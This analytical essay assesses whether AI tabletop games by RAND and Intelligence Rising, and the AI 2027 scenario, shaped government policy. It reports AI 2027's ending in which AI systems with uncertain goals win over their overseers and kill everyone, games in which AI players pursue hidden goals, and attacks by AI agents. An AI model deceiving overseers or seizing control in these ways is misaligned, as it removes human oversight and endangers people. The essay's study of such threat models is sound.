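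Three European games came closer to being commissioned exercises. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest et al., 2026) describes sessions in Germany, the Netherlands and France, each with 15 to 20 senior officials. RAND Europe developed them with Mila, an AI research institute in Quebec, and the UK AI Security Institute. The players acted as a cabinet whose country had publicly funded a successful AI model, FlowGPT. Criminals were using it for large-scale cyberattacks, so acting against its developer meant admitting that the government had backed a dangerous product. In the second turn, a rival model appeared with the same abilities and few safeguards. Anyone could download it, so pressuring one company could no longer solve the problem.

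The officials debated whether they faced a national crisis at all, and concluded that governments should agree in advance on when an AI incident becomes one. Unlike RAND's law students, they could have taken that idea straight back to a ministry. But the British government, which helped design the games, cannot set a crisis threshold for Germany.

### What governments have done since

A game can affect policy through players who return to their jobs or through its published report. The Robot Insurgency games were played in the spring of 2025, and the report came out that October. CISA had already published its playbook for AI security incidents in January, so the games cannot have led to it. The players' request for a response plan was still reasonable, because the playbook covers voluntary information sharing and not the shutdown of infected robots.

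In 2026, members of Congress proposed "kill switches" and extra resources for AI testing, which resemble capabilities on RAND's list. But the members cited the Hugging Face break-in, and that attack is enough to explain the proposals. The players also wanted the government to be able to analyse AI attacks quickly, and the staff cuts at CISA made that harder.

Some of the games' recommendations were not new. Players in the European and economic games wanted governments to evaluate AI models themselves instead of trusting the developers. The UK AI Security Institute, which helped organise the European games, was already doing this. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) describes ten games with 119 participants about the accidental release of an AI-designed virus. The participants' highest priority was better biological surveillance,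 which health experts were urging long before the games.

An unusual recommendation would be easier to trace. RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights on Economic and Societal Impacts Across Two Scenarios* proposes emergency spending that legislators approve in advance and that begins automatically when job losses from AI cross a threshold. If Congress passed such a law, an evaluator would have good reason to ask whether its drafters had played the game or read the report. The researchers used an internal AI tool to combine the notes from the 26 games and then checked the result, so the wording of a recommendation may not closely match what any player said.

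RAND's descriptions of the series name no official who credits a game with a decision. RAND would benefit from citing one, since it needs officials' time and donors' money. But its reports cover what governments should prepare, not what players did after the games, so the absence of an example is only weak evidence that the games had no effect.

### How Intelligence Rising works

Intelligence Rising leaves more to the players. It started in 2017 as a loose role-play about AI strategy, and its designers gave it fixed rules in 2019 and moved it online in 2020. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) reviews 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024, which took almost 200 hours in total, or about four and a half hours each.

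The players typically form four teams: the United States, China and two technology companies, such as Microsoft and Tencent. Each turn, a team chooses two actions of any kind, such as a treaty, a bribe or a cyberattack. It also divides its research effort among branches of a "technology tree", a chart of which AI advances depend on which. Teams choose without knowing the others' choices, and may keep their moves secret. The facilitator then decides what happens and adjusts each team's budget and its diplomatic, military and cyber power. The designers use "radically transformative AI" to mean systems that would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did. If a team builds it, a dice roll determines whether it is safe.

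The designers say the game is meant to explore plausible futures and to raise awareness of catastrophic and existential risks from advanced AI. Since raising awareness is one of its goals, it would be unfair to call the game a failure for not leading to a law.

Their list of games shows who arranged each one and whether the facilitators charged for it:

| Who arranged the game | Paid | Unpaid |
|---|---|---|
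| University courses | 7 | 0 |
| Think tanks and non-profit organisations | 4 | 3 |
| Training courses outside universities | 4 | 2 |
| Student groups | 3 | 3 |
| AI companies | 2 | 2 |
| Insurance companies | 1 | 1 |
| Conferences | 1 | 4 |
| Academic groups | 0 | 3 |
| Other | 0 | 3 |
| Total | 22 | 21 |

(The main text describes all five conference games as unpaid, but the list marks one as paid.)

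Fourteen of the 22 paid games were for courses or student groups. The list has no category for governments and shows no ministry as a paying client, though officials may have played at a think tank, on a training course or in one of the three games under "other". AI companies, which had the most direct power to act on what they saw, arranged four games. Gruetzemacher and colleagues do not name the companies or report any decision that followed.

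### What the facilitators concluded

The published findings are the reflections of three people who designed and facilitated the game and helped write the paper. Each first listed separately what they thought policy-makers need to hear, which patterns recurred, and how their own views had changed. A fourth author then led a session in which they grouped the answers. To help them remember the games, they had forms that facilitators had filled in after 17 of the 43, and reports to clients for about a quarter of all the games.

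Facilitators of Intelligence Rising recall that company teams often urged governments to take safety seriously while neglecting it in their own research. Players representing China usually acted as a single bloc with the Chinese company. In quite a few games, the side losing the race attacked to stop the leader. Games ended better when states built trust early and agreed on ways to verify a deal, or when the players paused development before building the most advanced systems.

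Some of these patterns come partly from the rules. The designers built the game so that companies would race ahead unless governments regulated them or prepared early, so it is unsurprising that government teams kept falling behind. The facilitator also decides whether an improvised treaty or sabotage attempt succeeds. Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge this and warn that the three facilitators were similar in age, gender and academic background and had shared lessons with one another for years.

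Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) reported that six years of these simulations supported fears that competition would push companies to adopt unsafe technology recklessly. The article gave the findings a wider audience but made them look stronger than they are. A game can show what informed people expect governments and companies to do under pressure, but that isn't evidence of what they will do.

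The facilitators say that players' beliefs could change a great deal, and that the game made it normal to discuss futures that professionals might otherwise dismiss as speculation. They made AI advance faster in the game than they expected it to in reality, to persuade players that progress might surprise them. The faster pace later proved more accurate than their own estimates, so any players it persuaded changed their beliefs in the right direction.

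But the game rarely reached people who had never thought about the subject. At least 39 of the 43 games included players with expert knowledge of AI, and in at least 25, most players worked in AI development or governance or were training to do so. All five conference games took place at effective altruism events, and many people in that movement already worry about AI. The game could do little to raise awareness among such players, as with the audience at Soares's Harvard talk.

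The best-documented changes in belief that the facilitators report are their own. They became significantly more afraid that an AI race could lead to war, and more willing to accept a Chinese victory in the race if an agreement protected the independence of Western states. They had watched the game many times, whereas most players presumably saw it once.

In 2024 the facilitators described their remarks on players' beliefs as impressions, and announced that three of them and Lara Mani would evaluate the players in a separate study, using surveys and interviews. The journal version of the 2024 paper, *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (2025), still listed the study as forthcoming in February 2025, and it does not seem to have appeared since.

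### Benefits that might show only in a crisis

The organisers have a serious argument that the games can be useful even if no budgets change. Smith and colleagues expect US policy on AGI to develop mainly through crises rather than in advance, because the effects could be enormous and nobody knows what form they will take. On this view, a game is useful if an official in a crisis already knows which question to ask first and whom to call. Jim Mitre, who directs the RAND division that runs the games, said in RAND's *Artificial General Intelligence and National Security* (2025) that he did not want the government to "stumble into that world". RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* promises that players will refine how they make decisions in a crisis.

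The comparison with drills is a good argument. Nobody judges a fire drill by whether it changes the school's budget, and if the games work like drills, the lack of visible decisions so far means little. The argument is also convenient for the organisers, because nobody can fully test it until a serious crisis happens, but evidence from smaller crises and from the design of the games does bear on it.

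Drills work largely through repetition, but RAND designed its game for breadth. It wanted as many kinds of people as possible to try each scenario, and ran Robot Insurgency with different participants each time. Someone who plays once has practised for two hours, which is probably enough to remember that attribution matters but not enough to form a habit. The practice also helps only if the players are in office when the crisis comes. American administrations often appoint people who served in earlier ones, so some of RAND's former officials will return to government, but people already in government would mostly handle a crisis 12 to 18 months away. Contacts made in an exercise also weaken when people leave, as probably happened when CISA lost so many staff after its 2024 exercises.

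Players can also rehearse bad habits. In RAND's *Cyber Surprise* scenario, a Chinese AI system is rapidly closing the security holes that American spies use to enter Chinese networks. Cyberattacks then hit the United States and Taiwan, and the evidence against China is inconclusive. The newsletter article *Wargaming an AGI cyber surprise* reports that many players in the six games wanted to sabotage the system or use their remaining access before they lost it, although they knew little about what the system could do. An official who practised that response might choose it faster in a real crisis. RAND's facilitators partly guard against this by asking players to reconsider their first advice once they know more.

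Britain's experience with pandemics comes closest to a full test, since a real emergency followed a large rehearsal. The clearest benefit of Exercise Cygnus was a draft law rather than a change in habits. Personal experience of the exercise may have helped in ways that nobody recorded, but more than three years passed before the virus arrived, so people had time to forget and change jobs.

The Hugging Face break-in was a smaller test of Robot Insurgency itself. A year earlier, RAND's players had predicted that the government would not know who was behind an attack by AI agents, and that most of the people able to analyse the agents would work for private companies. Both predictions came true, and OpenAI itself eventually revealed who was behind the break-in. The game had drawn players' attention to the right questions, which is an achievement for a two-hour exercise. But there is no public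 evidence that any official who had played it responded differently in July 2026.

RAND could test part of its argument without waiting for a larger disaster. It already plans to rerun the scenario with changes, such as giving players a quick way to identify the attacker. It could invite some earlier players back and compare them with newcomers of similar rank. Observers who did not know which group was which could record how soon each group asked about attribution, how long it took to agree on first steps, and whether it later regretted any of its choices. This would measure how people act under pressure, though only in a game, whereas the freight researchers measured opinions.

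So far, the public evidence places both series firmly at attention, the first of the five levels. Intelligence Rising probably also changed some players' beliefs, the second level, but the evidence for this is the impressions of the people who ran the game. RAND has published lists of what players wanted without measuring whether they already wanted it before playing.

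## AI 2027, a published scenario without a client

RAND and the designers of Intelligence Rising invited people to play their games and hoped officials would use the results. The AI Futures Project, a small American non-profit, published AI 2027 online on 3 April 2025, although nobody had asked for it or promised to act on it. Vice President JD Vance had read it within seven weeks, so it is a good test of how far a scenario can get without a client.

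### One story with two endings

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) tells the story of OpenBrain, a fictional American company that uses its AI systems to speed up its own AI research. In 2025 its agents are impressive but unreliable. The company then builds the world's largest data centres to train Agent-1 with about 200 times as much computation as GPT-4. By 2027 it has Agent-4, which makes the company's research 50 times faster, but the staff cannot tell whether Agent-4 has the goals they tried to give it. A Chinese rival, DeepCent, is two months behind.

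The story then splits into two endings. In the "race" ending, OpenBrain carries on, its AI systems win over the people in charge, and they eventually kill everyone. In the "slowdown" ending, a committee cuts Agent-4's copies off from their shared memory and the company returns to systems it can understand, but a small group ends up with enormous power.

AI 2027 states that its goal is accurate prediction and that it recommends neither of its two endings. Its writers finished the race ending first, then added the other to show a more hopeful path from roughly the same starting point. They drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people.

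Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author, had published a shorter scenario in 2021 that foresaw American controls on chip exports and training runs costing $100 million. OpenAI hired him a year later. He broke with the company in mid-2024 and founded the AI Futures Project to write the sequel, according to *Introducing AI 2027* on Astral Codex Ten, the blog of Scott Alexander, who rewrote the team's drafts in a livelier style. The other authors were Eli Lifland, who ranks first all-time in RAND's forecasting contest, Thomas Larsen, who had founded an AI policy group, and Romeo Dean, a Harvard student.

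The AI 2027 team wrote for the public. In the AXRP podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland said the team knew of no good scenario that followed events all the way through. They hoped to start a broad conversation and offered prizes for the best rival scenarios. But an official could hardly use AI 2027 for a stress test, which needs several contrasting futures. It gives readers one detailed future with a fork near the end. Reading it is closer to hearing Nate Soares's talk at Harvard, which moved its audience's average opinion in one direction.

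### From a website to the vice president

*AI 2027: Media, Reactions, Criticism*, a blog post the AI Futures Project published that spring, reported that almost a million people visited the site in the first few weeks. Kokotajlo appeared on the New York Times podcast Hard Fork and on conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck's show, and team members gave talks at Harvard and OpenAI. The writers joked that internet memes had been their real aim and that attention from policy-makers was "just icing on the cake". In Europe, the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank, listed AI 2027 among the projects it had consulted for its own scenarios.

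AI 2027 reached Vance through the newspaper columnist Ross Douthat. On 15 May 2025 the New York Times published Douthat's interview with Kokotajlo, *An Interview with the Herald of the Apocalypse* (Douthat, 2025). Six days later Douthat released an interview with Vance, recorded in Rome after the inauguration of Pope Leo XIV, according to Metacast's podcast listing, *JD Vance on His Faith and Trump's Most Controversial Policies* (2025). Vance told Douthat that he had read Kokotajlo's paper and that the subject worried him. When Douthat asked whether the government could pause AI if it seemed to be getting out of control, Vance answered that he did not know, because China might carry on while America stopped.

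People who worry about AI risk disagree about how much this exchange mattered. Supporters of AI 2027 compare it with what an American politician would normally say. For more than a decade, Washington has treated each new technology as a contest the United States must win against China, so the usual answer to a question about pausing is no. Vance left the question open and raised the practical problem of how anyone would know whether China had paused too. In the supporters' view, few pieces of writing by five people have had that much effect.

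Critics reply that policy did not change, and that Vance's answer shows why. They argue that a politician who sees a choice between pausing alone and beating China will always reject the pause, and that a story about a close race makes that choice more vivid. On this view, AI 2027 may even have prepared Vance to reject a pause.

Others go further and think that such stories encourage the race. A guest on the podcast episode *Nathan Goes to China #3*, from The Cognitive Revolution, accused AI 2027 and *Situational Awareness*, another widely read forecast of AGI by 2027, of "hyperstition", which means describing a future in a way that helps to bring it about. In answering critics, the AI Futures Project argued that a lead of a few months would become a large gap in abilities because AI research would speed up so much. A reader who accepts this and forgets the race ending, in which the winner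 loses control of its AI, might conclude that America should speed up.

Vance has made a similar argument about leads. He told Beck that the United States was perhaps 12 months to two years ahead of China and might never regain its edge if China caught up, TheBlaze reported. But officials and AI companies were saying such things long before April 2025, so the resemblance is no better evidence for the critics than his open answer on pausing is for the supporters. Settling the matter would require comparing that answer with what he said about pausing before he read AI 2027.

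Vance's later remarks suggest that a vice president's unease can last without changing policy. In September 2026 he spoke of a "spiritual dark energy" around some uses of AI, which Axios contrasted with the administration's support for deregulation and data centres (*Vance sees some "spiritual dark energy" around AI*, 2026). He was talking mainly about people treating AI as a person, which is not the danger in AI 2027.

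### Fiction, forecast or marketing

In late 2025 the team pushed its forecasts further into the future. The cognitive scientist and AI critic Gary Marcus took this as an admission of defeat. He reported in *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed* that Sriram Krishnan, then a senior White House adviser on AI, had noticed the change and was angry at having been misled.

The description of Krishnan's mood comes from Marcus, who had been attacking AI 2027 since its publication. If accurate, it is the best sign that the scenario had affected beliefs inside the White House, because an adviser who had never taken the date seriously would have little reason to be angry about it. But an opponent of regulation could also use the delay to embarrass people who wanted more regulation, whatever he had believed before. Krishnan had worked on the administration's plan for national AI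 rules, so he was one of the few readers who could have turned a belief into policy. He announced in June 2026 that he was leaving, without giving a reason, according to Dawn's *White House AI policy adviser Krishnan to leave position* (2026).

Marcus called AI 2027 "a work of fiction, not a work of science" and thought events were very unlikely to unfold as described. He compared the story to marketing for OpenAI and Anthropic, since investors give more money to companies that seem close to AGI. He also claimed that America had built its entire national AI policy around the idea that AGI was near, partly because podcasters popular in the White House had given critics no airtime.

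The writers had never claimed that their exact story was likely. They called the task impossible and compared it to the American military's war games about Taiwan, which are useful even though no real war would follow the script. In November 2025 they responded to reports of a postponement with a note on the website. It explained that 2027 had been the single most likely year when they published, and that their median dates, by which they gave even odds, were somewhat later. In January 2026 the AI Futures Project published a longer correction, *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, accusing several newspapers of substantial errors.

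The most likely year for AGI can differ from the median year, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 5 per cent chance of arriving in 2026, 16 per cent in 2027, 14 per cent in 2028, 10 per cent in 2029 and 7 per cent in 2030, and spreads the other 48 per cent thinly over later years. The most likely year is 2027, but the chance that AGI arrives by the end of that year is only 21 per cent. The median is 2030, when the cumulative chance first passes 50 per cent. The forecaster could honestly set a story in 2027 while expecting AGI to arrive in a different year.

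The reply is sound, but most readers of a work called AI 2027 will remember the year, not the distribution. Kokotajlo has since said that a title without a year would have been better.

AI 2027 estimated that progress to full superintelligence would take about a hundred years without help from AI and about one year with it. Steve Newman objected that such a large speedup requires almost every part of the research to go faster. If AI did 95 per cent of the work 1,000 times faster and the remaining 5 per cent went at the old pace, a hundred years would shrink only to a little over five. The writers endorsed a reply by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt. He argued that once AI is better than the best human researchers at everything, no part of the work has to wait for a person, although a shortage of computing power for experiments could still slow the work.

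Another critic, Peter Johnson, found that one of the team's forecasting models gave much the same answer almost regardless of how capable AI was at the start. The writers admitted building this part in a "quick-and-dirty" way and said they had relied more on a different method. These exchanges support part of Marcus's charge, since some of the modelling was weaker than it looked. But the writers published their assumptions and corrected mistakes when critics found them, which is unusual in fiction or marketing.

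Marcus's claim about national policy is harder to defend. If the White House had believed AI 2027, it would also have worried about losing control of AI. But in September 2026 President Trump called the idea of AI taking over the world a "HOAX", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Democratic leaders panic and GOP divides as AI fears spread* (2026). The administration may have got its sense of urgency from scenarios like AI 2027, but competition with China and the prospect of investment would explain the same policy.

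### Dates that moved both ways

After Marcus had announced the postponement, the forecasts moved earlier again. In April 2026 Kokotajlo brought forward his median date for AI that could replace a company's software engineers (AI Futures Project, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026). In August Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) shortened the forecasts slightly in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. A much larger change came on 10 November, when Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slowed development. They define this as the point when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI.

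| Date of forecast | Who | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | The AI 2027 team | AGI | 2027 the likeliest single year, medians later |
| November 2025 | Lifland | AI better than top experts at almost everything | Median 2035, compared with 2031 in April |
| April 2026 | Kokotajlo | AI replaces a company's software engineers | Median mid-2028, previously late 2029 |
| August 2026 | Kokotajlo | Superhuman AI researcher | Even odds before 2029 |
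| November 2026 | The whole team | Superhuman AI researcher | Probably in 2027 |

The milestones differ, so the rows do not form a single series, but anyone following the project would have seen the predicted danger move later for several months and then earlier.

The main reason for the November change was a report by METR. It estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in earlier years and guessed that AI caused about 80 per cent of the speed-up. Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times faster, a level that the companies in AI 2027 reach five months later. In August, even the most aggressive version of their model had given less than a 4 per cent chance of so large an effect by November. They published quickly and warned that the analysis might contain errors. Their simpler extrapolations gave dates between July 2027 and the middle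 of 2028.

Outsiders could not check the most important evidence, because Anthropic had redacted it. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reported that research OpenAI published later in November found only a small increase in OpenAI's own rate of progress on a similar measure. In *AI #194*, the newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz thought that there was a real danger in 2027 but that many people had changed their forecasts too much.

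Mowshowitz also warned that some people would treat a quiet 2027 as proof that the forecasters had been wrong about everything. He compared the forecasters to the pollster Nate Silver, who gave Donald Trump a real chance in 2016 when others thought Hillary Clinton was almost certain to win. If Clinton had won, Silver should have lost only a little credibility. By the same reasoning, forecasters should expect events to come later than their median date half the time.

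That defence works for people who read the probabilities, but a busy official is more likely to remember that the date changed. Krishnan's reported anger suggests that such changes can lose an official's trust. An adviser who stopped listening when the forecast moved later may not start again when it moves earlier, and by November Krishnan had left the White House.

Changing forecast dates also make planning hard. Suppose a government wants technology to check whether other countries are keeping a treaty on AI, and developing it would take three years. Officials who accept a 2035 forecast can put off the spending until after the next election, and those who accept a 2027 forecast may think it is already too late, so either date can become an excuse for doing nothing. The Government Office for Science avoids this problem by giving its scenarios no probabilities, so nobody can accuse it of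 postponing anything. A commissioner that relies on dated forecasts could look for measures worth paying for on either date.

### Scenario scrutiny

The team also changed what it used scenarios for. The AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* proposes that anyone recommending an AI policy write a plausible story in which the policy is in force and makes the world better, asking at each step what happens next and whether everyone is acting on their own incentives. If no such story holds together, something is wrong with the proposal.

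Scenario scrutiny makes the proposer write out how the future would unfold, which can expose gaps that an ordinary stress test's table of scores would hide. For instance, many American strategies aim to beat China to AGI. If the United States wins by a year, its government must decide how to use that year, and proposers who have to describe it may find they don't know what the government should do.

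The writers also apply the test to legal liability for AI companies. In AI 2027, OpenBrain can continue with Agent-4 and risk losing control of it, or shut it down and lose its lead to DeepCent. The threat of a lawsuit does little to affect that choice. The writers accept that liability may still be useful against other dangers, such as criminals misusing AI. But this example depends on AI 2027 being roughly right, and a supporter of liability could write a different scenario in which lawsuits decided the outcome.

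AI 2027 acknowledges weaknesses in its format. Detail can make a story seem more probable than it is, and readers may argue over incidental points. A time-pressed policy-maker also needs a short list of ideas more than a long narrative.

The clearest recorded change of plan was made by the writers themselves. While drafting their next scenario, they wanted the United States and China to agree to a pause before either had superhuman programmers. They then realised that the two governments could not check each other's compliance, because much of the necessary technology did not exist. They went back and added a crash programme to develop it, and they say that this changed their policy priorities. On the five levels, a scenario had reached a planning document, though the document was its writers' own.

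The result was the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026 with the subtitle "Plan A". The project calls it a recommendation, not a prediction. In the story, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030, but decisive action by the American and Chinese governments delays it until 2040. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* explains that the plan depends on a joint system of AI regulation with China, because the American government realises that it cannot control events while the race continues. A joint system answers the difficulty Vance had raised about a one-sided pause. A podcast episode from Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, presented the plan as an example of scenario scrutiny.

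The project also runs tabletop games and has invited people who work in AI policy to join. Players represent governments, companies and the AI systems, whose goals the game assigns partly by chance, so the other players do not know whether the AI is on their side. In one version, an alarmed and competent American government leads an international pause, and in at least one run the humans won easily. When the Chinese government tried to lead the pause instead, it had too little leverage over the United States and the AI systems won. Policy-makers can learn from such games that a plan's success depends on who proposes it. But participants play under the Chatham House Rule, so outsiders cannot trace a player's later decisions, and one game is a small sample for judging a treaty.

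### In front of Congress

Washington took up the idea of slowing AI in September 2026, mainly in response to events. Sanger and Volz's *As fears of AI catastrophe magnify, Washington stirs, but mostly slumbers* covers the Hugging Face break-in, a letter from more than 1,300 computer scientists, the public resignation of the Anthropic employee Jacob Coxon and an essay by Anthropic's chief executive calling for a global slowdown. It reports almost no substantive response from the government. On 23 September lawmakers led by Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a permanent ban on superintelligence and a new department to police the industry (Barrett 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*). No bill or executive order appears to cite AI 2027.

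A week later Kokotajlo testified before a Senate subcommittee about rogue AI agents. His opening statement (Kokotajlo 2026, *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*) does not mention AI 2027. He introduced himself as a former OpenAI forecaster who now led a research non-profit. He asked AI companies to be much more open and to move computing power away from automating AI research. He said OpenAI and Anthropic were using about half of their computing power for AI research and development, and that cutting this to 10 per cent, for example, would slow the race considerably.

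Liu (2026) reports in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* that the hearing was about the break-in. Senators disagreed over the point that had troubled Vance. Joni Ernst, a Republican, said that China would not pause if America did. Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, doubted that China's government, which restricts the internet so tightly, would let AI agents operate unchecked.

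AI 2027 may have helped Kokotajlo get the invitation, because it had made him much better known. But newspapers had covered his break with OpenAI a year before the scenario came out, and senators investigating OpenAI's agents had good reason to call a former employee anyway. In October he testified to New York's city council alongside Coxon and a former Google DeepMind researcher, according to RTTNews' *AI Researchers Warn Of Catastrophic Risks During New York City Council Hearing* (2026). The council, too, had reason to hear from him even without AI 2027.

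Even a senator who had learned from the story would probably cite the real break-in instead, because it is more persuasive in a debate than fiction. On the public evidence, AI 2027 clearly reached the first level, attention, and had a more senior reader than most exercises get. It probably reached the second level, belief, in some readers. Vance's worry and Krishnan's reported anger both suggest this, though nobody recorded what either man thought beforehand. No government plan, budget or rule visibly changed because of AI 2027.

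The new Congress could provide better evidence. Democrats won at least 250 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate in November, according to Wiblin's *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*. They could still need 40 more votes in the House and 11 in the Senate to override a veto by Trump, who opposes binding rules. A legal limit on the share of computing power that a company may spend on AI research would be a clearer sign of Kokotajlo's influence than a measure with wide support, such as whistleblower protection. Even then, the limit would more likely have come from his testimony or the group's later proposals, and AI 2027 would deserve credit only for making senators want to hear him.
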